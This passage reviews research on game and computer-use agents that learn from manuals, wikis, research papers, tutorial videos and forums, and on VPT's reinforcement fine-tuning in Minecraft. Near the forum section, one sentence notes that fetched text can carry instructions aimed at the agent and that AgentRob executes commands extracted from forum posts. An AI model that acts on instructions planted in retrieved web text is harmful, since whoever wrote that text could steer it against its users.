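X is the grid, which contains words such as "fire goblin" instead of pictures. Conv extracts features from neighbouring cells, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The network computes γ and β from the text, so a document about fire monsters can strengthen the features that respond to "fire". It also uses the objects on the grid to emphasise parts of the text.

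In the simplest version of the game, where monsters stand still and each team has one monster, txt2π won 83% of rounds with rules it had not seen in training. Other networks levelled off at about 49%, typically by attacking the right monster with a randomly chosen weapon. The full game has moving monsters, larger teams and more varied phrasing, and txt2π won only 23% of rounds when trained on it directly. Training on easy versions first and adding complications one at a time, over about 250 million frames, raised its win rate to 55% on a small grid with unseen rules. Zhong and colleagues note that people solve the game consistently.

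The low score doesn't show that the text is too hard to interpret. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals* (Wang, Wang et al., 2021) divided the task between two networks. A "manager" reads the document and names the next object to reach, and a "worker" receives only that object's position and chooses the moves. Together they won 84% of games on the small grid and 96% on a larger one. A worker given perfect instructions won about 86% and 96% on the same grids, so the manager made almost no mistakes. Most losses happened when monsters trapped the agent in a corner.

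The manager works backward from the goal, naming the monster first and then the weapon that beats it. When it had to name the weapon first, the win rate on the small grid fell to 43%, because the right weapon depends on the monster.

Wang and colleagues trained the manager on 80,000 successful sequences found by an agent walking at random, and they gave it a list of the objects present. Most agents don't get this help. Random walking could find successful sequences because the grid held only four objects, but in Minecraft it would almost never do so.

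In *Select-to-Act*, Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026) went back to learning from play, with only a million steps. Their method splits the document into sentences, and one network, the selector, picks a sentence every ten steps. A second network chooses the actions, and that sentence is the only part of the document it receives. The selector's reward is the predicted reward for those ten steps, plus a small bonus if the situations the agent passed through have vectors similar to the sentence's vector. Picking a new sentence at every step worked noticeably worse, while intervals from 5 to 20 steps gave similar results.

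| Version of the game | txt2π, 100 million steps | Reader, which plans with a learned world model | Select-to-Act | Planning with the real simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monster, simple wording, fixed order | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| One monster, natural wording, shuffled | 50% | 63% | 79% | 97% |
| Two monsters, simple wording, fixed order | 24% | 50% | 60% | 83% |
| Two monsters, natural wording, shuffled | 24% | 24% | 29% | 83% |

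An agent that picks one of two weapons and one of two monsters at random wins about 25% of the time. So on the hardest version, the earlier methods did no better than an agent that ignores the document, and Select-to-Act did only slightly better. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their method with the manager and worker, which had far more training and access to the list of objects.

### A reward drawn from the manual

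Text can also supply the intermediate rewards that a sparse-reward game lacks. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, did this for four Atari games with a system called Read and Reward. It works in three steps:

1. A question-answering model extracts short answers from the manual. It gets general questions, such as what the objective is, and one question about each of the ten most prominent objects, such as what happens when the player hits a ghost.
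2. A larger language model receives these answers and decides whether a player who wants to win should hit that object. A "yes" is worth +5 and a "no" is worth −5.
3. While the agent plays, a program checks whether any object's outline overlaps the agent's. Each overlap adds that object's +5 or −5 to the reward.

The larger model is needed to draw conclusions that manuals often leave unstated. The Skiing manual states that hitting an obstacle costs time and that the aim is to finish fast, but not that hitting trees lowers the score.

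In Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, the researchers withheld points until the end of each game. The table shows how the manual affected two learning algorithms, the fairly simple A2C and the much stronger Agent57.

| Game | A2C | A2C with manual | Agent57 | Agent57 with manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −23 | −5 | −23 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 452 | 580 | 708 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 2 | 14 | 2 | 38 |

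These gains are large, but they depended largely on withholding the points. When points were available as usual, the manual sped up training but didn't improve the final scores. The A2C result for Breakout is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives −4.5 instead of 14. Breakout never deducts points, so the negative figure is probably a misprint.

Replacing the two-page official manual with Wikipedia's description, which for Ms. Pac-Man is less than four lines long, gave the same scores. This makes sense because the agent receives only a list of yes-or-no answers, and both texts led to similar ones. Reducing the text to these answers also loses conditional advice. In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts are dangerous until the player eats an energy pill and valuable just afterwards, but a single fixed answer has to cover both cases.

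### Recipes as a tree of subgoals

Minecraft's recipes resemble plans, since each one lists what the player needs beforehand. In *Ghost in the Minecraft*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this structure to guide an agent that needs no neural-network training. For each target item, a program retrieves the related recipe and wiki paragraphs. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, then fills in a form with the item, quantity, materials, tool and a few sentences of advice.

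For a wooden pickaxe, the form lists three planks, two sticks and a crafting table. The program then fills in a form for each of those and for their ingredients, until it reaches items with no prerequisites. It works through the resulting tree from the bottom up. For each subgoal, the language model writes a list of actions such as "approach" or "mine", and hand-written scripts carry them out. When an action fails, the game's code returns the reason and the model revises its list.

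Zhu and colleagues added these parts one at a time and played 40 ten-minute games with each version:

| What the language model had | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final goal | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus a tree of subgoals | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Plus reports on each action | 77.5% | 20% | 5% |
| Plus wiki text and recipes | 100% | 57.5% | 35% |
| Plus plans that had worked before | 100% | 95% | 67.5% |

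The wiki text and recipes raised the diamond rate from 2 in 40 games to 14 in 40. Much of this gain probably came from knowing the depth at which each ore is most common. Diamonds are most common between levels 10 and 12 in the version of the game used, so an agent that doesn't know this can spend the whole ten minutes digging at the wrong depth. The complete system also obtained all 262 items on the researchers' list at least once.

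VPT, after reinforcement learning, got a diamond in 20% of its games. The comparison favours the newer system because its scripts receive the agent's exact location and the types of nearby blocks from the simulator, while VPT had only the screen image and a player's mouse and keyboard. However, VPT had 20 minutes per game instead of ten.

### Playing a game from its research paper

Minecraft is a poor test of whether an agent uses the text it is given, because the agent's language model was probably trained on the same facts. In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) chose Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft that they say was released after GPT-4's training data ends. The only guide they used was the paper that introduced the game.

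The program feeds the paper to a language model paragraph by paragraph and keeps the paragraphs that the model classifies as relevant to play. It then condenses them into lists of objects, goals, actions and requirements. At every step of the game, GPT-4 receives these lists and a written description of the screen, then answers nine fixed questions, such as what the last action achieved, which subtask matters most and whether the requirements for each candidate action are met. The answer to the final question is the next action.

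Crafter gives one point for each of 22 achievements and adds or subtracts a small amount when the agent gains or loses health. Given the full paper, GPT-4 averaged 12.3 over five games, compared with 14.3 for human experts. DreamerV3, the best reinforcement-learning method at the time, averaged 11.7 after training for a million steps. GPT-4's lead over DreamerV3 was well within the variation between runs. The lead was clearer on a separate score that gives more weight to rarely unlocked achievements, where GPT-4 got 27.3% and DreamerV3 got 14.5%.

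Without the paper, GPT-4 averaged 0.5, less than the 2.1 of an agent that acts at random. This is strong evidence that its success depended on the text. How the model used the text also mattered. When given the same lists but asked only for the best action, GPT-4 averaged 2.4. With all nine questions in one long list, it averaged 4.3, because it often lost track of its earlier answers. The full system shows it only the answers that each question depends on. A game can take up to 4,500 queries, which cost about $270 at 2023 prices.

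### Wiki knowledge inside a language model

In Crafter, GPT-4 made almost no progress without the text. In Minecraft, GPT-3.5 still made a stone pickaxe in 77.5% of games without the wiki, which suggests that it had learned the common recipes in training and didn't need the wiki for them.

Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) relies heavily on GPT-4's prior knowledge of Minecraft. GPT-4 proposes the agent's next task and writes a short program to carry it out, using a software library that controls the player. If the program fails, GPT-4 receives the error and tries again. If it works, Voyager saves it for reuse. The agent collected 3.3 times as many distinct items as earlier agents built on language models.

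Knowledge stored this way can contain errors that are hard to spot. Voyager sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which didn't exist in Minecraft at the time, and sometimes tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. Minecraft's developer added copper swords in 2025, so the same proposal would be correct in a current version. A wiki page can at least be labeled with the game version it describes.

Motif (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model's knowledge to reward an agent playing NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game that fans have documented at length. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, compared pairs of short messages that the game displays, such as a note that the player has found a hidden door, and picked the more promising one. A second network learned a reward from these choices. An agent trained on this reward alone scored more of the game's own points than an agent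 trained directly on the points. Motif resembles Read and Reward but doesn't use a manual.

Later models play much longer games. According to Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, the model finished Pokémon Blue with the help of software that fed it information about the game. But it spent many hours looking for an item called Tea to give to a guard. Tea exists only in the 2004 remakes. In the original game, the guard accepts a drink from a vending machine. Web pages describe both versions, and the model evidently mixed them up.

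*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a guide helps by having language models play 25 text adventures from the 1980s with and without the official hint booklets. The models generally got further with the booklets but still left most of the games unfinished. These results are from mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

### Where correct text still fails

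Text doesn't help with things that the agent can't perceive. The table shows how much of this problem each project solved in advance.

| Project | What the agent received instead of the raw screen | How it acted |
|---|---|---|
| Branavan and colleagues | Terrain, cities and units, from the game's code | Named moves |
| Zhong and colleagues | A grid of words | Steps on the grid |
| Wu, Fan and colleagues | Object positions, from the console's memory in three games of four | Joystick actions |
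| Zhu and colleagues | Inventory, location and block types, from the simulator | Hand-written scripts |
| Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues | A written list of nearby objects, made by matching icons | 17 named actions |

The exception is Skiing, where Read and Reward worked from the screen image. One model outlined the objects and another matched each outline to a word from the manual. The outlines were usually right, but when the skier touched a tree, the software sometimes merged the two into one object labelled "tree", so no collision registered and the agent received no penalty. The detector is therefore least reliable at the moment of contact, which the reward depends on detecting. The agent still improved on random play by 60%, though it remained about 50% behind Agent57, which had needed 80 billion frames. SPRING has a similar gap because it turns off icon matching at night, when the game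 darkens the screen.

Guides also leave out steps that seem obvious to their writers. To measure the effect, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues deleted the lines stating that a player must stand near a crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe. Eleven later achievements depend on that step, and GPT-4's average fell from 12.3 to 9.4. The model eventually guessed the missing requirement, but lost time on several failed attempts. Even the full paper never presents placing a stone as useful, so GPT-4 never did it, although it is one of the 22 achievements and an agent acting at random does it easily.

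GPT-4 could recover from a failed attempt because the attempt took only a few steps and the model could detect the failure. Zhu and colleagues' reports on failed actions also help a planner recover. Without them, the planner may repeat the faulty step indefinitely.

A correct rule is also useless to an agent that lacks the motor skill to apply it. DEPS, an earlier Minecraft agent, also had a language model write the plan, but a policy trained in advance carried out each step. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, DEPS made a stone pickaxe in 73.3% of games and an iron one in 10%, and it found a diamond in 0.6%. Their own agent, which used scripts to carry out its steps, found a diamond in 67.5%. The two systems also differ in their planning and in the text they use, so the scripts don't explain the whole difference. But small failures add up over a long plan, as they do over the sixty presses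 needed to get a log. Without retries, a plan of 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds only 36% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues chose scripts partly because it's hard to know in advance what a learned policy can do. Without this information, a planner may keep assigning steps that the policy will fail. Scripts avoid the problem in Minecraft because the simulator reports where everything is, information that a robot's camera doesn't provide.

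## Finding the right page, post or clip at the right moment

Most of the agents in the last section worked from a manual, a paper or a set of wiki pages that researchers had picked for them. An agent that can search the whole web has to find the useful passage itself, a task called retrieval, often before it has identified what information it lacks. In two studies from late 2025, software agents consulted YouTube tutorials as they worked, and their success on desktop tasks rose by only 1.6 to 3 percentage points. Later projects got larger gains, especially on programs unfamiliar to the agent's model, by fitting the guidance more closely to each task. Almost no one has tested forum threads as a source.

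### Iron ore and no furnace

Suppose a Minecraft agent is trying to make an iron pickaxe, which takes three iron ingots and two sticks. It has three pieces of iron ore, two sticks, some coal, twenty blocks of cobblestone and a crafting table. Ore turns into ingots only in a furnace, which the agent doesn't have but could make from eight of the cobblestones. It has all the materials it needs and lacks only the knowledge of how to use them.

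A common way to search text is to convert the query and every stored passage into vectors, then return the passages whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction as the query's. This finds passages about the same thing as the query, but they may not help the agent. For example, an agent that has iron ore may need a furnace to smelt it. If the program builds the query by describing the screen and the inventory, the query will mention the ore but not the furnace, which the agent doesn't have yet. The closest passage will then probably explain where to find iron ore.

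A better query comes from the gap between the goal and the inventory.

| Query | Passage likely to come back | Use to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "stone tunnel, iron ore, cobblestone" | The depths at which iron ore is most common | None, since it already has the ore |
| "best furnace for iron" | A blast furnace takes five iron ingots, a furnace and three smooth stones | None, since it has no ingots or furnace |
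| "turn iron ore into iron ingots" | A table row: iron ore, smelted in a furnace with fuel, gives an iron ingot | Reveals that it needs a furnace |
| "furnace recipe" | Eight cobblestones around the edge of the crafting grid | It can build one immediately |

Both bad results are accurate and on topic. Finding the good ones takes two searches, because the agent can't look up the furnace recipe until the first search shows that it needs a furnace.

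### What to store, when to search and how much to show

A program can store a wiki as whole pages, sections or single table rows. A whole page about furnaces includes the recipe along with details the agent doesn't need. A single row is short, but "cobblestone, 8" means nothing without the page title and column headings, so the program has to store those with it. Tutorial videos have the same problem as whole pages, since ten minutes of footage may contain thirty useful seconds.

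Another option is to rewrite the source. *TutorialGUI* (Fu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turns software tutorials into entries that record a goal, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the settings a user can change, the steps and the expected result. A similar entry for the blast furnace would list five ingots as a condition, so a program could check the inventory and rule out the entry if there were too few. At the start of a task, TutorialGUI's agent receives at most two entries and one card of background facts, or nothing if none fits.

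A video's title is often a poor guide to its contents. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, give the example of a video titled "Excel Tutorial 2024" that demonstrates LibreOffice Calc, a different spreadsheet program. Their system collects more than 50 YouTube results for each task, uses the subtitles to work out what each video covers, and scores each video's relevance from 0 to 1. It always keeps the highest-scoring video and adds another only if that one scores at least 0.5. The system raised success on OSWorld, the benchmark of Ubuntu desktop tasks, by 4.5 to 7.5 points for three agents. Because it always keeps one video, the agent gets a poor one when no good tutorial is available. The prompt partly guards against this by presenting the advice as reference material and instructing the agent to trust what it sees on screen if the two conflict.

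Searching at the start of a task is cheap, but the agent doesn't yet know where it will get stuck. The video-trained agent built by Sun and colleagues tries the task alone first, then watches a recording of its attempt and grades it from 0 to 9. The program averages over the model's uncertainty about the grade:

$$s=\sum_{c=0}^{9} c\,P(c)$$

If the model gives grades 4 and 8 equal probability, for example, the score is 6. When the score is below a set threshold, the agent tries again with guidance from a tutorial video. It starts with the video that yielded the longest guidance and, if it fails again, moves to the next longest. Length is a crude sign of usefulness, but the model can also mark a video as containing nothing relevant.

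An agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded will not search. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 2,116 failed desktop attempts by cause, and the most common cause was misjudging whether the task was complete.

### *Watch and Learn*: one set of videos, two uses

*Watch and Learn*, a project by Google and Ohio State University, used an inverse dynamics model to recover the clicks and keystrokes in tutorial videos. The results served both as examples for an agent to consult and as training data.

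At run time, Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the task and the first screen and writes a search query. For a task about raising VLC media player's maximum volume to 200%, the query was "vlc increase max volume". The system fetches the top 15 YouTube results, uses Gemini to remove talking heads and cropped or blurred footage, and keeps three videos. The agent gets all three at the start of its prompt as sequences of screenshots, short explanations and actions. The filter checks picture quality, so relevance seems to depend on the query and YouTube's ranking.

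For training, the team searched for tutorials on 69 programs and collected 53,125 videos. The table shows the results on OSWorld-Verified with up to 50 actions per task.

| Model | How it used the videos | Without videos | With videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Examples in the prompt | 19.0% | 22.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | Examples in the prompt | 21.8% | 24.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examples in the prompt | 43.9% | 45.5% |
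| Jedi, an agent that plans with o3 | Examples in the prompt | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Training | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Training | 27.3% | 31.1% |

Training produced the largest gain, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B could do almost none of the tasks beforehand. No model used the videos in both ways, so the table doesn't show which use is better. Qwen also needed a lot of data. It reached 3.3% with 10,000 videos and 4.9% with 25,000, and most of the improvement came from the remaining 28,000 videos.

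In one ablation (a test that removes or replaces part of a system), prompt examples containing only screenshots didn't help any of the three general models. Adding the recovered actions raised their scores by 0.5 to 1.7 points, and adding Gemini's written explanations raised them by another 1.1 to 1.9. In a second ablation, o3 scored 21.8% with randomly chosen videos instead of relevant ones, the same as without videos. The whole gain therefore came from relevance, and irrelevant examples did no harm. The paper attributes the lack of harm to accurate action labels, but o3 may also have just ignored examples about other programs.

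The gains were largest in Chrome, the image editor GIMP and VLC, which have plenty of step-by-step tutorials. After training, 22 of the 48 tasks that Qwen solved were in Chrome or GIMP. But the paper's figures aren't fully consistent. Its breakdown by program lists 98 solved tasks for o3 with videos, which would be 26.6% instead of 24.3%. Differences of one or two percentage points between versions are therefore weak evidence.

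### Choosing a clip at every step

*Watch and Learn* gives the agent whole tutorials and lists this as a limitation. In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cut tutorials into short clips and let the agent switch between them as it works.

The system first turns the task into a general search query. For example, a request to fill each empty cell in part of a spreadsheet by copying the one above becomes "LibreOffice Calc, fill blank cells with value from above". The system takes up to 50 YouTube results per query and keeps those in English that are under ten minutes long. A language model shortlists up to ten by title and description. A vision-language model then checks each video's transcript and ten of its frames, and rejects videos that don't show the right kind of program in use. Of the 361 tasks, 211 ended up with videos,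 an average of 3.6 each, and the other 150 had none.

With another set of prompts, the model labels the actions in each video, discards the irrelevant ones and treats every unbroken run of two or more actions as a possible clip. A video with N actions has N(N−1)/2 such runs, or 190 for a video with 20 actions. The model writes a goal that each run accomplishes, such as finding every occurrence of something in a spreadsheet, and drops runs that don't accomplish anything complete.

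Before each action, the agent checks whether its current clip is still useful. If not, it reads the clips' goals and shortlists up to three from each video. It then looks at the first screenshot and the list of actions for each shortlisted clip, and chooses one or none. The chosen clip and its screenshots go into the prompt.

Liu and colleagues added this to Jedi, with GPT-5 mini as the underlying model. The table gives success rates on the 211 tasks that had a video.

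| What the agent received | Success |
|---|---|
| No tutorials | 46.8% |
| A summary of text tutorials from the web | 44.0% |
| Video transcripts only | 46.7% |
| Clips, chosen at each step | 50.3% |
| Clips from only one video per task | 46.9% |
| One whole video instead of clips | 45.8% |
| Clips with irrelevant actions left in | 46.6% |
| Clips without screenshots | 45.6% |

The full method gained 3.5 points, or about seven tasks, on the 211 tasks that had video. Over all 361 tasks, the gain was 2.1 points.

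Every ablation removed the entire gain. Each part may be essential, but chance could also explain much of a gain of only seven tasks. When Nguyen and colleagues ran agents three times each on nearly the same tasks, the standard deviation was often between one and three points. The consistent ablation results are some evidence that the parts matter, but not enough to rank them.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites, the clips raised success from 47.3% to 51.5%. This is weak evidence about searching, because other researchers had already recorded the videos to cover the skills in the benchmark. The gain was 10.2 points on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, but only 0.4 on a copy of Reddit, where the agent could already post and comment. Transcripts alone helped on GitLab but lowered success on the Reddit copy from 60.2% to 53.6%.

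### How close the match has to be

In Liu and colleagues' test, text tutorials made the agent worse. Nguyen and colleagues found that they helped, probably because they matched each tutorial to its task. They searched Google for a page that covered the task, and a person then followed the best one to see whether it worked. They found a working page for only 110 of 360 desktop tasks (31%) and for none of the 169 tasks in ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software. An automatic check had accepted at least one video for 58% of a nearly identical set of desktop tasks, which suggests that tutorials that look relevant are much easier to find than tutorials that get someone to the end of the task.

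For the remaining tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash received the instruction and the first screenshot, searched the web and wrote a tutorial. The table shows success rates with and without the tutorials. Desktop tasks allowed up to 50 actions.

| Model and tasks | No tutorial | Tutorial for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, desktop | 34.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, desktop | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, desktop | 65.7% | 68.2% |
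| Qwen3-VL-32B, scientific software | 14.8% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, scientific software | 29.0% | 44.2% |

The gains are smaller for the stronger models on everyday programs, which they mostly know already, and much larger on specialised software. On the 110 tasks with a working web page, Gemini's tutorials did about as well as the pages. A reviewer compared 20 pairs and preferred Gemini's version in 17, because it named the actual buttons and values on the screen while the web pages described a feature in general. Gemini is a strong model, so some of the gain may come from what it already knew rather than from the pages it found.

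Even a relevant guide can hurt if the agent gets it unedited. *MMG2Skill* (Che, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Minecraft tasks with wiki pages and walkthroughs that suited each task. Average scores fell slightly, from 43.9% without a guide to 42.2% with one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 33.3% to 23.3%. Human guides include related procedures and assume a starting point that may not be the agent's. Rewriting the guides as short procedures brought the average back to 43.9%. Letting the model revise those procedures after failed attempts, with up to five attempts per task, raised it to 66.1%, though the extra attempts probably account for part of that increase.

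In a case from that study that resembles the furnace problem, agents had to make sticks with bamboo in their inventory. Without a guide, they followed the more familiar recipe and went looking for wood. The guide included the recipe for making sticks from bamboo.

Testing a procedure before storing it also helps. Fu and colleagues found that letting GPT-5.5 search official tutorials for scientific software directly raised its average success rate from 19.9% to 24.6%, but lowered it from 12.8% to 8.8% on the mapping program GRASS GIS. They then had an agent run each extracted procedure in the real program, fill in missing steps and discard the procedures that failed. With the remaining procedures and the background cards, the average was 29.9%. It reached 48.2% after the agent had also explored the programs for operations that the tutorials leave out.

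### Forum threads

Wiki pages are organised by object and forum threads by problem. A player with ore and no furnace might post "I have three iron ore, why can't I craft the pickaxe?", which almost exactly describes the situation of an agent stuck at the same point. A wiki page probably wouldn't mention that mistake. A system that searches threads should therefore compare the agent's difficulty with the questions, then read the replies. A reply such as "you have to cook it first" is useless if stored without the question.

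The replies are harder to use than the questions. Some are wrong, and some are jokes, such as telling people that Alt+F4 unlocks a hidden feature, when it closes the program. Others are right only for certain versions of a game. For years, the standard advice for finding diamonds in Minecraft was to dig at about level 11, but a 2021 update extended the world downward, and diamonds are now most common near level −59. The old advice still applies in many Minecraft experiments, which use older versions where the world ends at level 0. An agent should therefore ignore threads that don't match its version, and the date of a post helps with this only if the agent's game version is also known.

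If the agent can undo a failed attempt, conflicting replies may all be worth trying, and it is sometimes better to start with a quick fix than with the most plausible one. Suppose one fix has a 60% chance of working and takes ten minutes to try, while another has a 30% chance and takes one minute. If the chances are independent, starting with the more plausible fix takes 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 10.4 minutes on average, and starting with the quick one takes 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 minutes. A reply from the original poster confirming that a fix worked is better evidence than upvotes, which people also give to jokes.

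All of this is reasoning about how such a system should work, because there is very little evidence. There appears to be no published test of an agent that consults human help threads when it gets stuck, or of one trained on such threads separately from other web text. The MineDojo team collected Reddit threads but didn't train on them. Large language models were presumably trained on many forum posts, but no experiment has isolated what those posts contributed.

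The closest work uses forums where agents write for one another. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), agents working on the same problem post their successes and failures, and the software automatically attaches each agent's best measured score to its posts. *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026) requires every post to name the assumption behind an approach, quote evidence for it and make a prediction that could turn out false. The platform in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) gives each research problem a discussion board where agents can record dead ends. These boards supply scores, evidence and records of failure that human threads often lack, so their results would be weak evidence about Reddit.

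Fetched text may also contain instructions aimed at the agent. The robot controller in *AgentRob* (2026) is designed to read forum posts, extract any command addressed to it and have a robot carry it out.

### Consulting a source or training on it

The same tutorial can be used to train an agent or to guide it during a task. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of each: TongUI turns web tutorials into a large training set, while RAG-GUI searches them during the task and writes step-by-step hints from them.

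| | Consulting at run time | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Searching, filtering and extra model calls for each task | A large cost once, then nothing extra per task |
| Freshness | The agent can use a new page at once, but old pages also stay in the results | New material requires another training run |
| Reliability | Fails when no source matches; people can see which source the agent used and remove it | Works without a search; errors are hard to trace or remove |

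Finding the right clip can take many model calls at run time. If each of Liu and colleagues' videos had 20 actions, labelling the possible clips in the 3.6 videos used per task would take nearly 700 calls before the agent started. The agent finished in slightly fewer steps than without videos (28.8 against 30.3), but each step could require up to three extra calls to check and choose clips. Storing the processed clips lets later tasks reuse some of this work. Fu and colleagues' library was reusable in this way, and the same entries improved three models without any training.

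Bad action labels seem to do more damage in training data than in prompts. *Watch and Learn* tested its own labelling method against TongUI's, and they got 91.7% and 72.3% of actions right, respectively. It then used TongUI's method to label its videos. As examples in the prompt, these worse labels lowered o3's score by 0.7 points and Claude's by 0.5. As training data, they lowered UI-TARS's score by 3.5 points on OSWorld and by 5.2 on a benchmark of Windows tasks, though Qwen, which started near zero, still gained 3.5 points from them. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, but an agent can disregard a bad example in its prompt more easily than a habit it learned in training.

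## Improving a pretrained agent through its own practice

A policy cloned from web video plays roughly like the people who upload it and isn't trained to pursue a particular goal. To get further, it has to practise. In VPT, still the clearest example, reinforcement learning turned a Minecraft policy that had never made a tool into one that occasionally made a diamond pickaxe. Practice can also erase skills learned from video, so Baker and colleagues penalised the agent for moving too far from its pretrained policy, and several later projects have done the same.

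### What copying leaves out

A cloned policy can't take instructions. Baker and colleagues tried to change this using the 17,000 hours of their video that had captions. They fine-tuned a smaller version of the policy on 30-second stretches of play paired with the words spoken around them, then gave it sentences such as "I'm going to collect seeds". It gathered noticeably more seeds when given that sentence and travelled farther when told to explore, but they couldn't get it to hunt or pick flowers. When they asked for a wooden pickaxe and it had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one, as most players would.

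Small errors also build up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how far. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations its demonstrator reached. Over T steps,

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost, with each step costing at most 1, π̂ is the cloned policy and π* is the demonstrator. The T is squared because one mistake can take the agent somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. Take 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of Minecraft, and an error rate of one in 10,000. In familiar situations the policy would make 0.1 mistakes on average. If the first mistake ruins everything after it, the average is 48. This is the worst case, since a Minecraft player who turns too far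 can usually turn back.

In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy, the learner acts and the expert supplies the right action for every situation the learner reaches. Mistakes then grow in proportion to T instead of T², as long as the expert could recover quickly from the learner's errors. But nobody can ask a YouTube player what they would have done in a situation the video doesn't show. An agent pretrained on web video needs another way to learn about its own mistakes, and VPT used a reward.

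### A reward for each step towards a diamond pickaxe

Baker and colleagues gave the agent ten minutes in a new world and rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. They listed these items by working backward from the pickaxe through each item's ingredients, so the reward built the game's recipes into the training.

| Items | Reward for the full quantity of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
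| Logs, planks, sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 | 8 |
| Coal, torches | 2 | 4 |
| Iron ore, iron ingots, iron pickaxe | 4 | 12 |
| Three diamonds, diamond pickaxe | 8 | 16 |

The full quantity is what a player might need, such as 8 logs or 20 planks. Each log earns an eighth of a point and each plank a twentieth, so the agent gains little by hoarding planks instead of making a crafting table. Only diamonds and diamond pickaxes have no upper limit.

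Even this reward is sparse in places, since people often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. It can also encourage the wrong behavior. The fastest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but this leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent needs it to make a stone pickaxe.

The agent practised for about 1.3 million episodes, or 1.4 × 10^10 frames, though an appendix to the paper gives slightly higher counts. That is about 22 years of game time, nearly three times the 70,000 hours of video it learned from. The run took six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs, with the CPUs mostly running copies of the game. To save compute, the team used a network half the size of the full VPT policy.

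The starting point made an enormous difference:

| Starting policy | Final reward | What the agent learned to get |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Almost none | Sometimes sticks, by breaking leaves, but never logs reliably |
| Pretrained on web video | About 13 | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Pretrained, then cloned on early-game video | 25 | Everything up to a diamond pickaxe |

A score of 13 fits the items in the second row, since everything up to the furnace is worth 8 points and the iron ore another 4. That agent had the ore and the furnace but didn't learn to smelt the ore. Baker and colleagues think the pretrained policy smelted iron so rarely that practice had almost nothing to reinforce. Reinforcement learning can make a rare success common, but it needs some successes first, as in the example of the sixty button presses.

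Baker and colleagues also tried starting from the policy cloned on house-building, which made far more tools before practice than the early-game policy. In preliminary runs with slightly different settings, it improved faster at first, but the early-game policy overtook it after 800,000 episodes and was more likely to smelt iron. The early-game policy was therefore the better starting point despite playing worse before practice, although the final gap was small and each result comes from a single training run.

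The best agent's success rates compare with those of human players given the same goal and the same ten minutes as follows.

| Item | Agent | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent matched or beat people at every step except the last, making the diamond pickaxe. About four in five of the people who found a diamond went on to make the pickaxe, compared with one in eight of the agent's games where it found one. The pickaxe takes three diamonds, so finding one isn't enough. The agent had also spent 22 years of game time practicing for this one goal, while the humans were good at Minecraft in general.

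### Forgetting and the penalty against it

A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights. When a pretrained agent practises chopping trees, each update also changes how it would use a furnace. No reward corrects that change until the agent reaches a furnace, and by then it may have forgotten how to use one.

In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues took a simulated robot arm that could already pick up and place objects and trained it to open a drawer before moving an object. The arm lost its ability to handle objects before it learned to open the drawer, and then struggled to relearn the lost skill.

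Baker and colleagues' remedy keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained policy and adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\rho\sum_a \pi_{\text{pre}}(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{pre}}(a\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}$$

Here π_pre is the frozen policy, π_θ is the policy in training and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability. Suppose the frozen policy opens a furnace 1% of the time in some situation. If training cuts that to 0.001%, the sum is 0.059, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The penalty therefore discourages training from removing rare behaviour that hasn't yet led to reward.

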